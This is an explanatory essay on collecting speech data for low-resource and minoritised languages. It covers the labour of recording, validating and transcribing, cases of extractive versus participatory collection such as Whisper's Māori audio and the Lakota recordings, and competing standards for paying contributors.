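# Paying for speech data: compensation, labour and extraction in minoritised communities

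## What work goes into a speech dataset, and who does it?

Speech recognition is software that turns speech into text. Dictation, captions and voice assistants all rest on it. Developers build it by training a model on many hours of recorded speech, paired with written transcripts of what the speakers said. For English, Mandarin, Spanish or French those hours run into the thousands. For most of the world's 7,000-odd languages they barely exist, and about four billion people have no voice technology in their own language as a result, by the estimate in CLEAR Global's *1. Introduction* to its handbook on voice data. (CLEAR Global is a non-profit that helps people get information and be heard in whatever language they speak.)

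In recent years universities, non-profits and technology firms have tried to close the gap by going to speakers and recording them. Many of those speakers have little money, and many belong to communities with little say over what outsiders do with their language. Collecting speech therefore raises questions of labour and ownership as well as engineering: whether to pay people, how much, and who controls the recordings afterwards. Answering these questions requires first understanding the work, which consists of several jobs that differ greatly in how long they take and how many people can do them.

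### "Low-resource" and "minoritised"

A low-resource language has little of the recorded and written data that developers need to build language technology. A minoritised community is a group of any size whose language or identity a more powerful society has pushed to the margins. People often use the two terms for the same languages, but "low-resource" refers only to the amount of data.

The number of people who speak a language doesn't determine whether it is low-resource or minoritised. About eight million people in Ghana, Togo and Benin speak Ewe, yet it is low-resource. Even Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, only reaches the middle tier in CLEAR Global's *2.2 Data imbalance & low-resource languages*. Rengmitcha, a language of Bangladesh, has roughly six speakers left. It is one of 42 mostly unwritten varieties that Rashid (2026) documented in *Oral to Web* with 77 speakers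 and 43 validators. A minoritised variety can also belong to a high-resource language. African American Language is a variety of English, the best-resourced language, but speech recognisers make more mistakes on it than on standard American English.

Being minoritised and being low-resource do tend to go together, and Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) trace this to colonial rule in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*. Colonial governments imposed English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, which then became the languages of paperwork, universities and eventually the web, where training data comes from. On this account, institutions made other languages low-resource, and whether a language counts as minoritised depends on which language it is compared with. Akan, one of Ghana's largest languages, is dominant beside a small language like Ikposo but marginal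 beside English.

### Why the audio needs text, and why the web falls short

During training, the model guesses the text of each recording in the collection. The training software compares each guess with a human transcript and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Most models need several hundred hours of transcribed audio to be of practical use, according to *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025).

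Training on recordings paired with transcripts can greatly reduce speech recognition errors. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In *WAXAL*, a Google-led collection of African speech, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 on 19 African languages. Its error rate averaged about 122%, worse than the 100% a blank page would score. After further training on transcribed recordings in each language, the average fell to 51%, which is still roughly one error for every two words.

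Models can learn something from audio alone, and the WAXAL release includes about 11,760 hours of untranscribed audio for that purpose. But someone still has to supply examples of how the sounds are spelled, and correct transcripts to measure the model's errors against.

For a well-supplied language, developers can copy much of this from the web. Diack and colleagues point out that large YouTube collections lean heavily towards languages that already have plenty of data. What the web holds for smaller languages is often religious. The main resource for Ewe has been the Bible, and scripture read aloud contains few words about clinics or bus fares, and little of the hesitation and language-mixing of ordinary talk. Synthetic voices are a possible alternative. Diarra and colleagues cite an estimate that they cost under 1% as much as human recordings for Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa, but consider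 them much less valuable as training material than real speech.

### One clip, from prompt to release

UGSpeechData is a useful example because the University of Ghana team that built it, with money from Google, described each role. *Advancing automatic speech recognition for low-resource Ghanaian languages* (Wiafe, Abdulai and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,384 accepted hours of speech in Akan, Ewe, Dagbani, Dagaare and Ikposo. Suppose one clip records a woman in the town of Keta describing, in Ewe, a picture of a market stall.

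A recording begins with a prompt to get a person talking. The simplest prompt is a sentence to read aloud, because the transcript exists before the recording. This is called scripted speech, and it requires a stock of usable sentences and speakers who read the language easily, either of which may be missing. CLEAR Global's *3.1 Designing your project* reports that the team found only about 1,500 usable sentences for Shuwa Arabic in northeast Nigeria. Linguists had to write or adapt more, and up to three people recorded each sentence.

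In Ghana, Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Ewe Language Dataset*, held a focus group with literate and non-literate speakers and concluded that most participants would be unable to read Ewe. So they used pictures to elicit unscripted speech. Software collected about 8,000 images from sites such as Pinterest, and a panel cut them to 1,000. Each chosen image had to suit Ghanaian life and allow at least three different descriptions of 15 to 30 seconds.

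Writing good prompts is skilled work. *SWIVURISO* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3,000-hour dataset in seven South African languages, with a team of about three people writing prompts for each language. Each team wrote at least 2,000 questions directly in its own language to avoid the stiffness of translation. The teams learned to ask people why they liked their favourite fruit as well as what it was, because the second question alone gets a one-word answer. For the scripted part, the project drew sentences from sources such as a farming magazine, a government newspaper and translated manuals for goat keepers.

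Next, someone has to find the speakers. The Ghana team advertised on social media, asked participants to bring in others, and visited villages, where school heads and community leaders gave the team access. Each recruit described ten pictures, and language experts admitted those who followed the rules on at least eight. Of about 2,000 Ewe recruits, 1,905 passed. The South African project also required identity documents and face checks to keep out fraudulent entries.

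Fluency is the only skill in the pipeline that a whole community has, but recruiters found more speakers for some languages than for others. The team gathered about 1,000 hours in each language, from 2,151 speakers of Akan and 461 of Dagaare. The average Akan contributor therefore recorded about thirty minutes, and the average Dagaare contributor over two hours. Women recorded only 16% of the Dagbani clips.

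To record, the woman in Keta opens an app on her own Android phone or a borrowed tablet and talks. The app will not start if there is background noise, and will not save a clip that falls outside 15 to 30 seconds or contains a pause of three seconds. The rules also forbid filler words, avoidable English and openings like "I see". Wiafe and colleagues report that a recorder took four to five hours to complete the full set of 1,000 pictures, which seems too low. Even at the 15-second minimum, 1,000 clips contain more than four hours of sound, and at the actual average of about 20 seconds they contain five and a half, not counting time spent looking, thinking or starting again. Few people completed the set, and the average was 144 accepted clips each.

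Her clip then goes to validation, where another speaker checks that the recording is clear and matches its prompt. At least two validators heard each clip, and a third settled disagreements. They rejected about 3% of roughly a million clips. The job takes a good ear and patience more than formal training. The main paper calls the validators language experts, but the Ewe validators were thirty of the original speakers, retrained by the team. Hearing every clip twice comes to about 11,000 hours of listening across the project, including around 75 hours for each Ewe validator. In CLEAR Global's Nigerian projects, contributors could become validators only after recording an hour of speech and reaching an 80% approval rate.

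### Why an hour of speech takes thirty hours to write down

Fewer people can transcribe a language than speak it. Millions speak Ewe, but the team relied on twenty linguists to write it down. The transcribers for all five languages were university students or lecturers who studied or taught the language. For Ewe and Ikposo, the team first had to build a keyboard with the right letters. The transcribers' instructions were to listen to three or four words at a time, type them, check them, and keep every self-correction the speaker made.

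The best measurement of how long transcription takes comes from Mali. Diarra and colleagues followed ten Bambara transcribers for 25 working days, during which the transcribers completed 53.6 hours of audio, at about 36 hours of labour per hour of speech. Professional English transcribers usually need three to six hours. When three of the Bambara transcribers then worked for a day under observation in a quiet office, the ratio fell to about 30. Power cuts, poor connections and cramped homes therefore explain only a small part of the gap, though the lower figure is based on only three people working for one day.

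The rest seems to come from limited literacy in Bambara. All nine transcribers who answered a survey had university degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French. They had to work out how to spell sounds they had seldom seen written and decide how to handle dialect forms. Even so, their task was easier than transcribing from scratch, since they only corrected drafts produced by software. An earlier Bambara project without such drafts took about 60 hours of work per hour of audio. For a newly documented language the figure can reach 50, according to *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (2025), partly because many such languages have no standard spelling and trained linguists must decide how to write them as they transcribe.

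Nobody has published the equivalent ratio for the Ghanaian languages. It could be higher or lower, because the transcribers there knew the written language well but typed everything themselves. The app assigned each of them up to 240 clips, about 80 minutes of speech, and withdrew any they had not finished after 48 hours. At the Bambara rate, a full batch would take 40 hours, so either these transcribers were much faster or few of them finished one. If the rate did carry over, the 518 hours of speech that the project transcribed would have taken over 15,000 hours of labour. Transcribing the whole collection would have taken about 160,000 hours, or some eighty years of full-time work for one person. That much labour would help explain why the team transcribed only a tenth of the audio, and why the wider WAXAL collection stopped at 10 to 17%.

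Reviewing transcripts takes people who are even harder to find. Chidi, Manukuza and colleagues, in *Digitisation of Oral Data for NLP of Low-Resource Languages*, recommend that a supervisor correct each transcript and a lead linguist then approve it. The Ewe team had two linguists transcribe every file separately and a third step in where they differed, which at least doubles the labour. Some differences have no right answer because Ewe has no fixed spelling for many borrowed words. The transcripts had both *masini* and *mashini* for "machine", and a speech recogniser that produces one spelling will be marked wrong where the reference transcript uses the other.

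The last step is release. Engineers and data-protection staff remove names, attach details such as age group and recording place, divide the files into training and test sets, and publish them under a licence. UGSpeechData is free for research, academic and educational use. Other projects may reuse the clip from Keta long after it was recorded. *MGhana-ST* (2026), for instance, reuses Ewe audio from the collection and adds translations that native speakers made by listening to the recordings.

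### The parties, and four ways of arranging the work

Local coordinators link the speakers with everyone else involved. In Ghana, these were field staff and "language leads"; CLEAR Global uses the same title for people who check quality, help with linguistic tasks and answer contributors' messages. CLEAR Global's *3.3 Building your team* reports that these leads sometimes had too much to do, and that the organisation would now try to split the job. Coordinators are hard to replace because they need to know the language, have the community's trust and have some technical confidence.

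Universities such as the University of Ghana, Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Pretoria design many of the projects and carry out the ethics review. Non-profits like CLEAR Global run others. Data companies recruit and record speakers, either for a fee or as partners. The firm Way With Words worked on the South African dataset, and Media Trust Ltd. collected studio voices for WAXAL. Governments can also be involved, as in Bangladesh, where a state computer council backed the fieldwork. Funders include the Gates Foundation and the Lacuna Fund, and a group of development donors has announced more than $100 million for AI in development, including language work. Technology firms may fund a collection, advise on it and later train models on it. Google did all three in Ghana. Diack and colleagues trained three models, including Google's Gemma 3n, on the WAXAL recordings, which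 include the five languages that the University of Ghana collected.

These parties combine in roughly four ways. In scraping, a developer copies speech and text that are already online, usually without dealing with the speakers. In volunteering, people donate recordings and checks to a shared pool, as on Mozilla's Common Voice. In paid tasks, an organisation sets the work and pays for each accepted piece, as UGSpeechData did with its speakers, validators and transcribers. In community-run projects, speakers or their own institutions decide what to record and on what terms others may use it. Marivate and colleagues point to Vuk'uzenzele, a South African set of nine hours from eight speakers, with a licence written to keep ownership in the community. Projects often mix these approaches. UGSpeechData paid by the piece, but a local university ran it and kept ownership of the data under the WAXAL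 agreement.

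## What separates extractive collection from participatory work?

The University of Ghana team behind UGSpeechData paid its speakers and kept ownership of the recordings. Google funded the project and later trained models on the data. Some people would call that a partnership and others extraction, partly because they disagree about what "extractive" means.

Extractive collection means taking language data so that control and most of the benefit go to outsiders. In participatory work, the community shares in decisions about goals, methods and use. Sharing in those decisions doesn't guarantee that the community ends up with control or benefit, so the two aren't exact opposites. For example, a community can take part in every decision and still see a company collect most of the gains.

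### Whisper and the Māori recordings

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that handles dozens of languages. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe training it on 680,000 hours of audio gathered from the web with transcripts already attached. Software discarded captions that looked machine-made and checked that the speech and text were in the same language. The process had no step for contacting speakers, though Radford and colleagues thank the millions of people who helped create the data.

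The training data for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous language. In early 2023 four members of Papa Reo, a Māori language-technology project, published a response, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where the developers of such systems got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release it for anyone to use. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted these central questions on his blog (Willison, 2023).

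Those questions are about authority, so making Whisper more accurate wouldn't settle them. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) includes interviews with several of the critics. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, compared data to land and natural resources, and warned that people without sovereignty over their data would be colonised again. Peter-Lucas Jones runs Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind Papa Reo. He thought AI tools could help revive Indigenous languages, but found it "concerning" that a non-Māori organisation had released a speech model in Māori. Te Hiku Media had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment.

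By then it was too late for Māori to withdraw the recordings. In *Māori language governance & removal*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed that developers work with Māori on how their data could be used, and retrain Whisper without it. Another user replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because only OpenAI held the training data. As a workaround, this user noted that Whisper begins each transcription by predicting the language of the audio, and suggested that developers set the probability of Māori to zero so that Whisper never predicts it. But the model would keep whatever it had learned from the recordings, and anyone else with a copy could leave Māori switched on. The user mahelona then explained that the critics wanted to know what the data was, where it had come from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and weren't asking for the data itself.

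An improved version of Whisper that OpenAI trained after the launch still got 38.5% of words wrong on a test of Māori sentences read aloud. Some of the 1,381 hours of audio labelled Māori may not be Māori. Radford and colleagues found that their language detector had labelled about 9,000 hours of translation training data as Welsh, though most of it was English speech with English captions. The same detector sorted the Māori audio, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how accurately it did so.

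Whisper clearly meets the half of the definition about control, because an outsider gained complete control of the recordings. Who benefits is harder to settle. OpenAI gave the model away, so a Māori developer can download and improve it. A firm that wants to sell Māori transcription back to Māori schools can do the same, and Māori have no say over which of these happens.

### The Lakota recordings

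Lakota elders at Standing Rock, a reservation that straddles North and South Dakota, agreed to let the Lakota Language Consortium record them. The consortium, a non-profit founded by people from outside the tribe to preserve the language, used such recordings to build a dictionary and textbooks, and sold the textbooks to schools. One of the elders was Delores Taken Alive. When her grandson Ray, who taught Lakota, asked for copies of the recordings, he learned that the consortium claimed copyright over the material. In May 2022 the tribal council voted to banish the consortium and two of its leaders from the reservation. Graham Lee Brewer reported the story for NBC News that year.

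The consortium said in its defence that it claimed copyright only in the materials it had made, not in the Lakota language. That distinction is real, and producing a dictionary takes years of skilled work, but it doesn't address the family's complaint, which was about the voice and knowledge of a relative. Someone who agrees to help save a language has not agreed to let an organisation sell what she said or decide who gets a copy.

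The Lakota elders knew they were being recorded and could have refused, unlike the Māori speakers in Whisper's training data. The project also produced books that Lakota classrooms used. Even so, the tribe ended up buying material based on its own elders' speech. Willing speakers and a useful product don't guarantee that the community keeps control, and a project that begins with goodwill on both sides can become extractive years later.

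### Participation as work, as consultation and as justice

One response to cases like these is to involve communities more. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn that "participation" covers very different arrangements, and they distinguish three kinds.

Participation as work means supplying or labelling the data a system needs, or improving the system by using it. Photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, did this work, as does anyone who picks out traffic lights to pass a website's security check. Most of these people are unpaid, and many don't know they are doing it. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views in workshops or short projects, but can ignore the answers. Participation as justice is a long partnership in which the people a system affects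 help to design it and have some recourse when it harms them. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can manage such a partnership while it needs its product to spread quickly into new markets.

Sloane and colleagues use "participation-washing" for projects that take credit for sharing power without sharing it. In their closest parallel to speech collection, Google sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from people in minority groups, after critics objected that image datasets contained too few of them. People signed consent forms in return for token rewards. They add that people in such schemes often get partial or misleading information, and may be too poor to turn the money down.

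The Ghanaian project mostly involved participation as work, with some consultation. The Ewe focus group had real influence over the method, persuading the team to use pictures as prompts. But the speakers in the group did not decide whether the dataset should exist or which companies could train on it.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, agree with much of this but hold that a person has to know she is participating in order to participate. By that standard, the Māori speakers whose voices were used to train Whisper were not participants at all, whereas on Sloane and colleagues' account they were unpaid workers. The two accounts lead to different remedies. An unpaid worker has a claim to consent, an opt-out and compensation, which Sloane and colleagues recommend. Someone whose voice a company took may want none of these and may prefer that the company had left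 the recording alone. Birhane and colleagues count refusal as a form of participation, and their example is the Māori community that recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018 and then kept the data away from companies.

Birhane and colleagues also warn of co-optation, in which a powerful organisation takes over what participants have made. Through co-optation, even a thoroughly participatory project can contribute to an extractive one. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, organised itself to build translation systems for African languages. Participants chose their own roles, voted on meeting agendas and produced test results for 39 languages. Birhane and colleagues call this empowering, but point out that a company with more data and computing power could use the open results to improve its own products and owe the network nothing.

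Participation can also lend legitimacy to decisions that people never really controlled. Britain governed parts of Africa in the 1920s through local chiefs and used their authority to make colonial rule look like shared government. Birhane and colleagues quote the planner Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process". Six of the seven authors worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, so they were describing a risk in their own employers' projects.

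It is also hard to decide who the community is. Invitations tend to miss people who can't read, have no spare time or know nobody in the right network, and the word "community" can hide differences of power between its members. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports interviews with 18 organisers of participatory AI projects in several regions. The organisers decided who took part, and relied heavily on groups they already knew. The study didn't include interviews with participants, but the pattern matches the Ghanaian recruitment, which went through school heads and community leaders.

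### Who starts, designs, runs and governs

If a single workshop and full community control can both go by the name "community-based", then researchers need a way to tell them apart. Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026), in *Vavanagi*, propose one. Vavanagi is a platform that members of the Hula community in Papua New Guinea run to collect translations and recordings of their language. Olewale and colleagues ask who starts a project, who designs its goals and methods, who runs it from day to day, and who owns and controls the data. The answers place a project on one of five levels:

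1. Outsiders consult members of the community but do the work themselves.
2. Members contribute data or feedback, while outsiders plan and run the project.
3. Members lead the daily work, following a design that came from outside.
4. Outsiders start the project, but the community's priorities substantially change its goals, methods and outputs.
5. The community starts, designs and runs the project, and governs the data.

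Olewale and colleagues put two projects, on Aromanian in the Balkans and Khinalug in Azerbaijan, at level 2. A project on Meher and Woirata, two Indonesian languages, reaches level 3 because speakers led the daily work. Projects on Tsuut'ina in Canada, Ladin in Italy and Nafsan in Vanuatu reach level 4. Vavanagi is the only project at level 5.

The scale makes it harder to pass off a level 2 project as community-led. However, Olewale and colleagues graded their own project, and the scale has no level for Whisper, whose developers consulted nobody. It also relies on the four answers moving together, so that a project started by outsiders usually stays under outside control. The answers can differ, as in Masakhane, where participants started and ran the work but had little power over what companies did with it afterwards.

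A project's place on the scale also depends on who counts as the community. A Ghanaian university designed and ran UGSpeechData and owns the recordings. The project sits near the top if the community is Ghana, but falls to level 2 or 3 if the community is Dagaare speakers, for whom a university in Accra is another outsider. Akan speakers and Dagaare speakers could reasonably grade it differently.

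Pay isn't one of the four dimensions, and you can't tell much from a project's level about what its contributors earn. Bird (2024), in *Must NLP be Extractive?*, describes a small collection that helps to separate pay from level. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist, has worked since 2017 in Kabulwarnamyo, an Aboriginal settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. He walked the same route with each of eight residents, who guided him past 18 places, including a spring, a sacred site and a gun safe, and explained each one in Kunwinjku. A senior elder approved the route. Bird paid the standard local rate for cultural work and kept the recordings, about an hour and forty minutes long, for use only in the community.

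Participatory work gives contributors a say in the project, which higher pay alone does not. If Bird had paid the guides the same fee and then sold the recordings to a phone company, they would have earned just as much, but the project would have been extractive. Doubling the fee would not have given them any more say. Google's selfie collectors similarly paid people a smaller fee for a signature and kept control of the pictures. At Masakhane, by contrast, volunteers did much of the work and ran the project themselves.

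| Project | Who started it | Who controls the data | What contributors got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's Māori audio | OpenAI | OpenAI, which has not released it | No payment |
| UGSpeechData | University of Ghana, with Google's money | The university, which licenses it to others | Payment for each accepted piece |
| Bird's guided walks | Bird, with an elder's approval | Kept for use in the community | The standard rate for cultural work |
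| Masakhane's translation work | The participants | Open to anyone once published | Mostly unpaid |
| Vavanagi | A member of the Hula community | The community | 0.10 kina a sentence, from a fund that urban members pay into |

A fair arrangement needs both good pay and community control of the data, because neither makes up for a lack of the other. A community that governs its own data can still ask poor villagers to work for very little, and an employer who pays generously can still take the recordings out of the community's control.

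### Bird's charge of colonial habits

All these tests assume that someone should be collecting the data. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) questions that assumption and includes his own earlier work in the criticism. He argues that technologists repeat colonial habits before they meet any speakers, and that these habits show in the phrases they use.

Bird objects to the phrase "zero resource". He tells of a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings of a language with translations. The scientist didn't want the linguist's transcripts, dictionary or list of sounds, and had no need to talk to any speakers, because the aim was to see what software could work out alone. Yet linguists have identified every language, and each has at least a word list. Bird argues that treating a language as blank pushes aside the people who know it, much as explorers "discovered"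 land where people already lived.

Bird also objects to "gold data", meaning clean recordings with complete and exact transcripts. Bird argues that transcribing everything gives linguists and speakers an enormous and menial job. It also permanently records people's slips, when they would rather leave good examples of their speech. The Ghanaian transcribers were told to keep every self-correction. This makes sense because a speech recogniser has to learn what people really say, but Bird's point is that keeping slips serves the software and can embarrass the speaker.

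He also dislikes "unwritten language", because it defines speech by what it lacks. The label makes writing look like the obvious next step, and text-based software the step after that. But many of the people Bird works with want something else. At a 2017 meeting on digital tools for Indigenous languages, Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, said that people revive a language by reconnecting with each other and their country, and that an app can't do this for them. After 25 years of linguists recording endangered languages, Bird finds little evidence that the recordings have played a significant part in saving any. He also complains that technologists rarely test whether their tools help.

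Bird would judge a project by how much of its funding goes to Indigenous participants, which products reach the community and whether people there can maintain them afterwards. Unlike the five-level scale, his criteria include money.

Bird relies on argument and his own experience more than on measurement, and most of that experience is with small Aboriginal communities in Australia. Other Indigenous people want the technology but object to who controls it. Jones, for example, criticised Whisper but leads an organisation that builds Māori speech recognition. So Bird's critique is a good reason to ask a community what it wants before collecting anything, but it doesn't show that the community will refuse.

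### If outsiders don't collect it, who will?

The best defence of outside collection is that a useful recogniser needs transcribed speech, which is expensive to produce. At the Bambara rate of about 30 hours of labour per hour of audio, transcribing 300 hours of audio would take one person four or five years. Few speakers of a small or poor language can pay for that, and companies see little profit in it. A rule that allowed only community-run projects might leave most languages without speech tools, while those for English improved every year. Requiring permission also has drawbacks. No single body represents everyone who uses Māori, and a developer who drops every language without clear consent ends up with a model that serves the languages of powerful countries.

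This is a serious argument, but it defends some kinds of outside collection much better than others. Scraping works only where the web holds plenty of speech. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on 102 languages and had no training data for 20 of them. For the most neglected languages, outsiders have to go and meet speakers, and can then ask permission and negotiate terms. The argument therefore supports the University of Ghana or CLEAR Global more than it supports OpenAI.

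Scraping more audio looks like a poor way to reduce Whisper's errors, even for Māori. Radford and colleagues estimate that Whisper's error rate halves with each sixteenfold increase in training data. On that trend, cutting the Māori error rate from 38.5% to about 19% would take some 22,000 hours of audio, which the web is unlikely to hold. Careful recordings are more effective per hour. Training on the WAXAL collection more than halved Whisper's average error on African languages, with far less audio per language.

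Members of a community can sometimes do the work themselves. Te Hiku Media has built Māori speech tools, and 1News reported in *'What is real?* (2025) on a synthetic voice that speaks the dialect of one iwi, or tribe. Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist, won a grant and hired one developer for a summer, along with Māori language experts. But New Zealand is a wealthy country whose government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040. Hula, with about 10,000 speakers, has its own platform but no speech recogniser yet. Rengmitcha has only about six speakers, who could hardly staff a project without help.

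Bird replies that many languages don't need these tools. In his 2024 essay, he counts about 500 languages supported by institutions such as schools and standard spelling, and about 6,500 that are mainly spoken rather than written. Speakers of these oral languages usually deal with the outside world in a "contact language", often a local variety of English or another large language. Bird would build speech recognition for contact languages, including the regional accents and dialects that current systems handle badly. For oral languages, he would instead build tools that help people learn from each other.

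That seems right for Kabulwarnamyo, where Kunwinjku speakers also use English and nobody looks up bus times in Kunwinjku. It would be a bad rule for someone in a Ghanaian clinic who speaks Ewe and little English, because a better English recogniser wouldn't help her. Ewe has a written form and millions of speakers, so Bird might well put it among the 500. Many languages fall between Kunwinjku and Ewe, and a researcher can't place them by counting speakers. Someone has to find out which languages people use at the clinic and the market, and whether they want software in any of them.

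### Does "extractive" cover all research?

Sloane and colleagues write that participation is "necessarily extractive" once a company designs, develops and deploys a machine-learning system, because the company's profits depend on using people's contributions far beyond the place where they made them. If extraction is unavoidable, the word can't be used to distinguish a careful project from a careless one. Ordinary research has the same features. A linguist who records a grandmother's stories leaves with the recordings, publishes a paper and may get a promotion, while the grandmother gets much less. By a loose enough standard this is extractive, and so is most medical and social science.

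If all speech data collection is called extractive, researchers have no reason to improve how they work, and careful ones may leave. A researcher who expects criticism whatever she does might choose to work on Spanish instead, where nobody will ask who benefits. Bird thinks it would be counterproductive for technologists to give up on Indigenous languages. He admits that the work is risky, that people within a community disagree, and that an outsider can spend years building relationships only for someone to shut the project down. He advises starting with a small pilot that puts relationships first, then giving the community a larger share of each new project.

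The word "extractive" is more useful when it refers to control and benefit, which are matters of degree that people can check. The criteria are whether speakers could have refused, whether they or an institution that answers to them can stop a use they dislike, and who gets most of the money and the working tools. The people whose speech was used to train Whisper could not refuse and cannot stop uses they dislike. The Lakota elders could refuse, but their families couldn't get the recordings back when they asked. The linguist with the grandmother's stories does well on these criteria if the family can have a copy and refuse publication, even though it is the linguist who gets promoted.

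UGSpeechData falls between extractive collection and participatory work. Its speakers knew what they were joining, could withdraw and were paid, and a university in their own country owns the result. But a Dagaare speaker who dislikes what Google builds from her voice has no obvious way to stop it. The project's critics and defenders would do better to debate that lack of control than which label fits the project.

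## What would count as fair pay for this work?

A community that controls its recordings still has to decide what to pay the people who make them, and speech technology has no agreed way to set that pay. Medical researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades, since they also need something that only certain people can supply. Only some of their answers apply to speech, because a volunteer's part in a drug trial usually ends after weeks or months, while a recording may stay in use for decades.

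### Six standards

The lowest standard is to cover speakers' costs, such as bus fares, lunch and mobile data, and to treat the recording itself as a gift. This suits a salaried teacher who records for twenty minutes at home, but not a market trader who loses an afternoon's sales and gets back only her bus fare. Covering only costs also leaves speakers as the only people working for nothing when the engineers, coordinators and transcribers are all paid.

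In 1999 the American bioethicists Neal Dickert and Christine Grady proposed paying research participants a standard wage. Dickert explains in *Expert offers suggestions for standardizing subject payments* that taking part in a study requires time, endurance and effort but no special skill, so he would pay a low hourly rate, close to what unskilled work earns in the same area, plus extra for uncomfortable procedures. Everyone who does the same thing would get the same pay. Paying a wage may commit a project to more than the hourly rate. Other workers have a claim to overtime, a safe workplace, compensation for injury and a union, and it is hard to see why people who earn a wage from research should not have the same.

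The wage model fits speech less well than it fits medicine. Fluency in Dagaare is common in a Dagaare village, but the project can't use anyone who lacks it. A wage tied to local rates will also be lowest where people are poorest. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, which concerns a trial in Kenya, describes "ethics dumping", in which researchers choose poor places because people there have few other sources of cash and will accept little.

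A living wage is the hourly rate at which a full-time worker can afford a decent life locally. It is based on what people need, which matters wherever the legal minimum is too low to live on. But it assumes a full-time job, and many speakers record only once, for a few hours, which won't provide enough to live on even at that rate.

A project can also pay the market price, meaning whatever it takes to recruit people with the right skill. This makes sense for transcription. The Ewe team relied on twenty linguists, and linguists can earn money elsewhere as teachers or translators, so a project has to match those earnings. However, a market price depends on the number of buyers as well as sellers. Rengmitcha has so few remaining speakers that they should be able to charge a high price, but if only one project wants recordings, it can offer them almost nothing. Dickert objects that the studies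 with the most money would recruit best.

Giving speakers a share of later revenue ties their pay to what the recordings turn out to be worth, which nobody knows when they are made. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* describes one way to do this through the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities set their own licences and can charge for their data. But many speech datasets never earn anything because projects release them free, and speakers may need the money right away.

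The remaining option is to pay the community as a whole, for instance by funding a language school. The argument for this is that no speaker invented the language she is recording. But a school doesn't pay individual speakers for the time they spent recording, and whoever runs the fund decides who benefits from it.

### One elder, seven sums

An invented case shows how much these standards differ. It is set in Canada, where several organisations publish what they pay Indigenous elders. An elder drives an hour to a studio, tells stories in her language for three hours, and drives an hour home. Fuel, wear on the car and lunch cost her $100. Suppose the local minimum wage is $18 an hour, a living wage is $26 an hour, and an interpreter in her language charges $70 an hour, including for travel time.

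Two of her three hours are usable and go into a dataset of 500 hours. A company later licenses the dataset for $100,000, and a fifth of that goes to contributors, or $40 for each usable hour. For comparison, the last row of the table uses an honorarium of $150 an hour. *Equitable Gratitude and Compensation for Community Members* commits the Tamarack Institute, a Canadian non-profit, to that rate as a baseline for some activities.

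| Standard | Calculation | What she gets on top of her $100 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Costs only | None | $0 |
| Unskilled wage | 5 hours at $18 | $90 |
| Living wage | 5 hours at $26 | $130 |
| Market price | 5 hours at $70 | $350 |
| Revenue share | 2 usable hours at $40 | $80, after the sale |
| Community benefit | The contributors' $20,000 goes to a language school | $0 |
| Honorarium | 3 hours at $150 | $450 |

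She could earn anything from nothing to $450 for the same afternoon. Her pay also depends on which hours the project counts. At the minimum wage, she would get $54 if the project paid only for time in the studio. Leaving out the drive would cost her almost as much as dropping from a living wage to the minimum wage.

The revenue share is the least predictable. If ten companies license the dataset on the same terms, she gets $800, and if the project gives it away, she gets nothing. The amounts in the wage rows would be lower in a poorer country. Where unskilled work pays $3 for an eight-hour day, five hours come to less than $2, though the recording may be just as useful to a developer.

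These standards cover different things, so a project can combine them. It seems reasonable to pay at least her costs and a living wage for all her time, including travel time, and to pay more for scarce skills. A project can add a revenue share or a community fund, but neither should replace wages, because a possible royalty or a promised school won't cover the elder's fuel.

### Is producing data a kind of labour?

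Paying speakers a wage assumes that they are doing work. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues extended that idea to everyone whose data trains AI systems. They argue that technology firms treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that belongs to whoever collects it. They propose treating it as labour instead, so that it belongs to the people who produce it and earns them an income.

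Part of their argument is that quality suffers when data is free, because the people best able to supply it have little reason to take care over it. Firms then coax help from their users or give the job to strangers who lack the relevant knowledge.

Pay also depends on bargaining power. When a market has only one or a few buyers, which economists call monopsony, those buyers can hold pay down. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which researchers varied pay at random. The amount of work people offered to do changed proportionally less than the pay did, so a buyer who cuts pay by 10% loses less than 10% of the work and has a reason to keep cutting. They propose competition between firms, new laws, and "data unions" that could bargain for contributors and call strikes. Two of the five worked at Microsoft, and they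 acknowledge that the company might gain from the change.

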